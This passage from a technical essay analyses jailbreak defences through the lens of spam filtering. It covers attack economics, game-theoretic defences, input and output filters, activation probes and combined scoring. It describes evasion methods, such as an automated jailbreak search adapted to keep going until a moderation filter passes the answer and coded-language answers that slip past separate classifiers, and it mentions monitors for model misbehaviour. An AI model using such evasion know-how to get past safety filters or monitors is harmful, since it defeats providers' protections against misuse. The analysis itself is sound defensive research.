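| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

A better detector still makes the attacker work harder. The average number of attempts per success is 1 ÷ (1 − recall), so raising recall from 99% to 99.9% increases it from 100 to 1,000. The attack stops paying when

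value of a success < cost per attempt ÷ (1 − recall)

The same condition applies to spam, but the values are very different. Each message that a mail server accepted from Storm earned about three thousandths of a cent. If a jailbreak prompt costs 2 cents, a detector with 99% recall deters only people who value the answer at less than $2. To deter someone who would pay $200, the detector would need 99.99% recall, and detectors with recall near that level usually flag far too many harmless prompts.

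Some jailbreakers have payoffs more like a spammer's. The app studio behind the fake dating profiles needed a steady supply of answers, and so do companies that carry out unauthorised distillation. Blocking 99% of their prompts would ruin their business. The same detector therefore protects a provider much better against bulk misuse than against a person with one dangerous question.

### When attempts are not independent

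The 63% figure holds only if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, sending a blocked prompt 100 times achieves nothing. Small variations may not help much either. Suppose an attacker tries ten ideas in ten versions each, and the detector either catches all versions of an idea or misses them all. The chance of success is then about 10%, the same as for ten independent attempts.

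Bans also lower an attacker's chance of getting a prompt through. If attempts are independent, an account that the provider closes after 20 blocked prompts has an 18% chance of succeeding before then.

Other dependencies help the attacker. People who learn from refusals improve their chances over successive attempts. A detector with an average recall of 99% might also catch every familiar jailbreak but miss every example of a new kind that makes up 1% of the test. Anyone who knows the new kind would get through on the first attempt.

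*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) provides some evidence on how jailbreak attempts depend on each other. It reports an automated search for jailbreaks against DeepSeek-V3, with 200 prompts per run. The search succeeded 79 times per run on average, with a standard deviation of 17. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation would have been about 7.

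Han and Zhu attribute the variation to clustering among jailbreaks. A search that finds one working prompt then finds many similar ones, while another search may take a long time to find any. There were only five runs, and the search was designed to return to promising areas, so the result partly reflects the attack program. But human jailbreakers also stick to what works, so treating their attempts as independent would probably also be wrong.

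### Blocking the neighbourhood of a jailbreak

Han and Zhu used this clustering in a defence. In their game, the chatbot moves first by giving a response, and the attacker chooses the next prompt after seeing it. If the attacker achieves a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0. A polite redirection is therefore risky, because it keeps the conversation going and may give the attacker an opening for the next prompt.

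The full game has far too many possible conversations to solve, so the Purple Agent program explores only a small part of it. After a harmless exchange, it generates several prompts an attacker might send next and tests them on the model. It stores every prompt that works, along with every real jailbreak, and blocks any new prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above about 0.94 to that of a stored prompt.

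Over 200 prompts, this cut the average number of successful jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 prompts per run, the reduction ranged from about 20% for a Llama model to 62% for DeepSeek-V3. But an attacker who needs only one answer does as well with 39 successes as with 79. Han and Zhu's payoffs imply this, since one jailbreak gives the attacker the full payoff of 1.

Han and Zhu consider an area of prompts stable when the average success rate of nearby prompts is close to zero. This average can be misleading, because if 1% of the prompts in an area work, the area looks almost safe, but an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. The defence seldom stepped in during attacks, and from this Han and Zhu infer that it rarely disturbs ordinary users. That is weak evidence, because the tests contained no ordinary traffic.

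### Deterring the search for a weakness

Majumdar and Chavan's model, from October 2026, treats attack and defense as a race to find a weakness and doesn't use feature vectors. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. If the attacker finds a weakness first, the attacker profits for as long as it stays open.

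Let m be the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, u the rate at which it repairs them once an attacker is using them, v the attacker's gain per day of access, r the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c the cost of that unit. Searching doesn't pay if

m × u ≥ v × r ÷ c

Suppose access is worth $200 a day, and one unit of effort costs $100 and finds weaknesses at a rate of 0.5 per day. The right side is then 1. If the defender takes an average of four days to find a weakness and one day to repair it, m × u = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is too low. The attacker's best reply is to spend $50, which gives an even chance of winning the race. Cutting the average repair time to six hours would raise m × u to 1 and make the search pointless, even if the defender found weaknesses no faster.

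This gives a good economic reason for the fast updates that some companies now make to their detectors. But it works only if the attacker's gain depends on how long the weakness stays open. That is true of a reseller or a spammer. If the attacker gets the whole value V from a single answer, the repair comes too late to matter, and the condition becomes

m ≥ V × r ÷ c

so the defender can deter the attacker only by finding weaknesses faster.

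Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In the version with a fixed repair speed, the defender should aim for full deterrence only if the cost of faster discovery is low enough relative to the harm it prevents. Otherwise, the defender should accept some successful attacks. Deterrence is harder to justify the more an attacker values the weakness. But the model measures harm as a loss per day of access, which makes little sense for a leaked weapon recipe.

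Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing eventually closes every weakness in a finite set, even if the rounds of testing aren't independent. The proof assumes that each remaining weakness has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round, that each repair works, and that later updates don't undo it. Dalvi and colleagues' filter violated the last assumption whenever an update undid its repair for an old good word.

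How long this takes depends on what counts as one weakness. If each round finds one of 1,000 equally likely weaknesses at random, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. That might be achievable if each weakness is a family of related prompts that one repair can fix, but if each is a single wording, there are more possible prompts than anyone could test. When the permitted length of a conversation keeps growing, the theorem guarantees only that the defender will eventually close each weakness, so some may still be open at any given time.

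### Training a model against an attacking model

Other researchers use games to train models, with a second language model playing the attacker. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains a separate detector this way. A generator writes prompts that are hard to classify, and the detector learns from them. The paper proves that the two converge to a Nash equilibrium if the designer chooses a suitable penalty. Brückner and colleagues similarly needed large enough penalties. The proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, but real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, so it may not reach that equilibrium.

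*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains the chatbot itself against an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It proves that a chatbot at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. A plain refusal earns the chatbot a reward of zero, so its equilibrium strategy must earn at least zero on average. If any prompt led to a reward of less than zero, the attacker would switch to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice.

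*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum assumption and gives the two models separate rewards. This seems more realistic for jailbreaks, as it does for spam, because a provider also loses when its chatbot refuses harmless questions, but a jailbreaker gains nothing from those refusals.

Like other adversarial training, all three methods cover only the kinds of attack that the attacking model produces. We can infer little about a human opponent from a proof about an equilibrium with that model.

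According to *MAGIC* (2026), the zero-sum theorem guarantees a safe response only on average, even at an equilibrium. Suppose a chatbot answers the same prompt 100 times, earning a reward of 1 for each of 99 safe answers and −50 for one harmful answer. Its average reward is 0.49, so it meets the guarantee, but an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can expect to get it in 100 attempts. *MAGIC* has the two sides take turns instead, and proves that every answer the equilibrium strategy can produce in that game is safe.

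## Combining input scores with model outputs and internal activations

Email filters have long added many weak signals into one score. A chatbot's provider can do the same, and can include signals that no email filter has, such as the model's outputs and internal activations.

### How SpamAssassin adds up its evidence

The free filter SpamAssassin runs hundreds of small tests on each message. Every test that matches adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the filter flags the message if the total reaches 5. SpamAssassin's manual calls this threshold "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for internet providers. The table applies points from its score file to an invented advertisement for medicines.

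| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| The text offers medicines without a prescription | 2.4 |
| The Bayesian filter gives a spam probability just over 99% | 3.5 |
| The message came directly from a home internet address | 3.3 |
| A link leads to a domain on a spam blocklist | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **11.7** |

Perfect padding would lower the Bayesian part to −1.9 and the total to 6.3. A filter with a threshold of 5 would still block the message, but one with a threshold of 8 would let it through. If the spammer also reworded the offer so that the first test no longer matched, the total would be 3.9, and both filters would let it through.

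A program called a perceptron sets most of the points. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the program searches for the values that give the fewest errors on known mail, with a target of about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. Taylor and colleagues also used a learning program, instead of Google's engineers, to set the weight of each feature. Some adjustment by hand is still useful. For example, SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* advises mortgage brokers to lower the points for mortgage-related words.

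The points for one test depend on which other tests are running. A match on one Spamhaus blocklist is worth 2.6 points when the Bayesian filter is off but 0.14 when it is on, probably because the Bayesian filter already recognises most of the spam from those servers. The points for the list of home internet addresses fall only from 3.6 to 3.3, so that list seems to provide evidence that the words in an email don't.

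### When a second detector helps

Suppose a perplexity detector and an embedding detector each catch 64% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless prompts. An alarm from either one is 64 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless prompt, so it adds log₂ 64 = 6 points to the log-odds that the prompt is an attack. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, those log-odds start at about −13.3 points for every prompt.

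| Evidence | Log-odds | Chance that the prompt is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before either detector runs | −13.3 | 0.01% |
| Alarm from the only detector in use | −13.3 + 6 = −7.3 | 0.6% |
| Alarms from both detectors | −13.3 + 6 + 6 = −1.3 | 29% |

The last row is correct only if the detectors make errors independently. If the second detector always gave the same result as the first, its alarm would add no information and the chance would stay at 0.6%, but the calculation would still give 29%. Naive Bayes has the same problem when it counts "mortgage" and "lenders" as separate evidence.

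Requiring two alarms also lowers recall, to 41% if the errors are independent. A provider that wants to catch more attacks can instead flag a prompt when either detector raises an alarm. The share of attacks that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Here both miss rates are 36%. Together the detectors miss 13% of attacks if ρ is 0, 24% if it is 0.5, and 36% if it is 1. The false-positive rate meanwhile rises to nearly 2% if the false alarms are independent. In the worst case, the second detector therefore doubles the false alarms without catching a single extra attack.

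Two perplexity detectors, one scoring the whole prompt and the other scoring windows of it, come close to this worst case against fluent jailbreaks because both flag improbable wording. An embedding detector can catch a fluent jailbreak that resembles a known one, but one unlike any known jailbreak may get past all three detectors. A provider gains more from evidence that doesn't come from the prompt's wording, such as the account's history, the model's outputs and its internal activations.

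### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

An email filter can't detect what the recipient does after reading a message, but a chatbot's provider can check the model's answer before the user sees it. An encoded request that an input filter can't decode may produce an answer in plain words, which an output filter can check. An output filter can also let a refusal through, no matter how suspicious the prompt was.

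*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole pipelines, with filters before and after the model. The tests used 417 harmful requests, ten kinds of attack, seven models and six filters. An attack got through only if the filter missed both the prompt and the answer.

Their first main finding is that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. A filter that flags everything would meet that standard, and one of the six, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless prompt in the test. But the finding doesn't depend on Prompt Guard. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 checked both the prompts and the answers, at most 9% of attempts got past both checks for every combination of attack and model, and usually less than 5% did.

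The next table covers harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak and harmless prompts on similar topics, such as the history of bomb technology.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

The second main finding is that the filters need a better balance between recall and precision. Xin and colleagues conclude that where recall is already high, developers should work on reducing false positives. Ordinary traffic contains fewer prompts about bombs, so the false-positive rates there should be lower. Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts in the BELLS benchmark. Prompt Guard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and the two studies may have counted those labels differently.

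Their results also show how much the output check added. The table shows some of the attacks on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column is the product of the two miss rates.

| Attack and filter | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed in both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, OpenAI moderation | 29% | 66% | 28% | 19% |
| DrAttack, OpenAI moderation | 30% | 65% | 29% | 20% |
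| TAP, Llama Guard | 13% | 31% | 8% | 4% |
| CodeChameleon, Llama Guard | 57% | 26% | 20% | 15% |

Checking answers with OpenAI's moderation tool caught only about one more attack in 100, because nearly all the answers it flagged came from prompts it had already flagged. But checking answers with Llama Guard cut the misses on CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, from 57% to 20%. Some of the missed answers were harmless, so a miss doesn't always mean a successful jailbreak. A few of the paper's results are also impossible, such as a filter that caught 57% of prompts but missed 50% at both stages, so small differences mean little.

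None of these attacks tried to evade the filters. Xin and colleagues changed TAP, an automated search for jailbreaks, to keep searching until the answer passed OpenAI's moderation tool. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. They take this as evidence that jailbreaking takes more effort when there is a filter, but the average search grew only from 2.0 rounds to 3.4.

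Attackers can also ask the model to answer in coded language that looks innocent to a filter that hasn't seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this worked against Anthropic's earlier system, which had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The disguises often made the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

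Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier system. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance, since testers would have had roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer at the old rate. The design still makes sense, because a coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code.

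### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes a token, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input. It needs little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, and it can raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. At each token, the probe compresses 5,120 activations from one layer into 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it computes a harm score. CPD Online also carries evidence from token to token, but it keeps a single running total and updates it by a fixed rule. The probe learned how to update its memory from about a million labelled chunks of text, each containing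 one request, action or explanation.

The researchers compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text and scored each chunk. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| | Probe, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit | Probe, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
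| Harmful sessions detected | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |

At the 5% limit, the probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful parts of a session but hardly better at recognising that a session contained harm. It flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The comparison also favours the probe because the same labelling system produced its training data and the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk.

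A 5% limit is high for a service where almost all use is harmless, because it would allow 50,000 false alarms per million sessions. But the harmless sessions in the validation set were unusually difficult. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, or 5,600 per million. At the 1% setting it flagged 0.09%, which is only three sessions, so the true rate is uncertain. The stricter setting also misses about a fifth of harmful sessions.

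The text monitors did better on short, isolated requests. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, another language model, caught 62.2% but flagged only 0.27% of harmless ones. The probe was trained on long sessions in which a model used tools, and a probe for a chatbot that mostly answers single questions might need different training data.

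With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, separate from the four running the model, reduced the text produced per second by 0.6%. Because of the extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing therefore produces more text per processor, unless the extra processor can serve several copies of the model.

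Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, the probe still missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that adapted to the probe would probably do better.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

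In Anthropic's tests, probes and text classifiers picked up partly different signals, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version, and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges, so if 100 of those exchanges were attacks, at least 400 of the flags would be false alarms.

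A model can also assess its own conversations for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't measure how much harm both systems miss. The assessment also comes too late to stop the response, so it is more useful for finding accounts to investigate.

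Activations may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read activations. The team is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model, not jailbreaks by users. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

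### What cheap scores can still do

Strong checks are expensive. In Xin and colleagues' test, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, or $9,600 per million. A provider can save most of that by using a cheaper detector to choose which conversations o3 sees. Relative to running the strong check on everything, the cost is

cost of the cheap check ÷ cost of the strong check + share of traffic sent on

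In one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total. A perplexity or embedding score takes far less compute, so using one as the first stage would bring the total close to 10% if it passed on the same share of traffic.

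The saving is worthwhile only if the first stage sends on nearly all the attacks, because the second stage never checks the rest. If the first stage flags 64% of attacks and the second would catch 95% of those, the system catches 61%. Neither perplexity nor embedding similarity is good enough to be the only first stage. A provider can still use either score to send additional prompts to the second stage, as long as another first-stage check, such as a probe, screens every prompt.

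The strong check can also use the scores as evidence. A windowed perplexity detector can mark the stretch of text that looks odd, and an embedding detector can supply the most similar known attack for comparison. If the provider adds the scores, it should learn their weights from data, as SpamAssassin does, so that overlapping evidence doesn't count twice.

A high perplexity should raise a prompt's risk score more than a low one reduces it. SpamAssassin subtracts only 0.001 points from the spam score of a message that passes SPF, because its developers expected that a larger reward would lead spammers to set up valid SPF records. A jailbreaker can get a low perplexity just as easily by writing normal sentences, so it should barely reduce the risk score.
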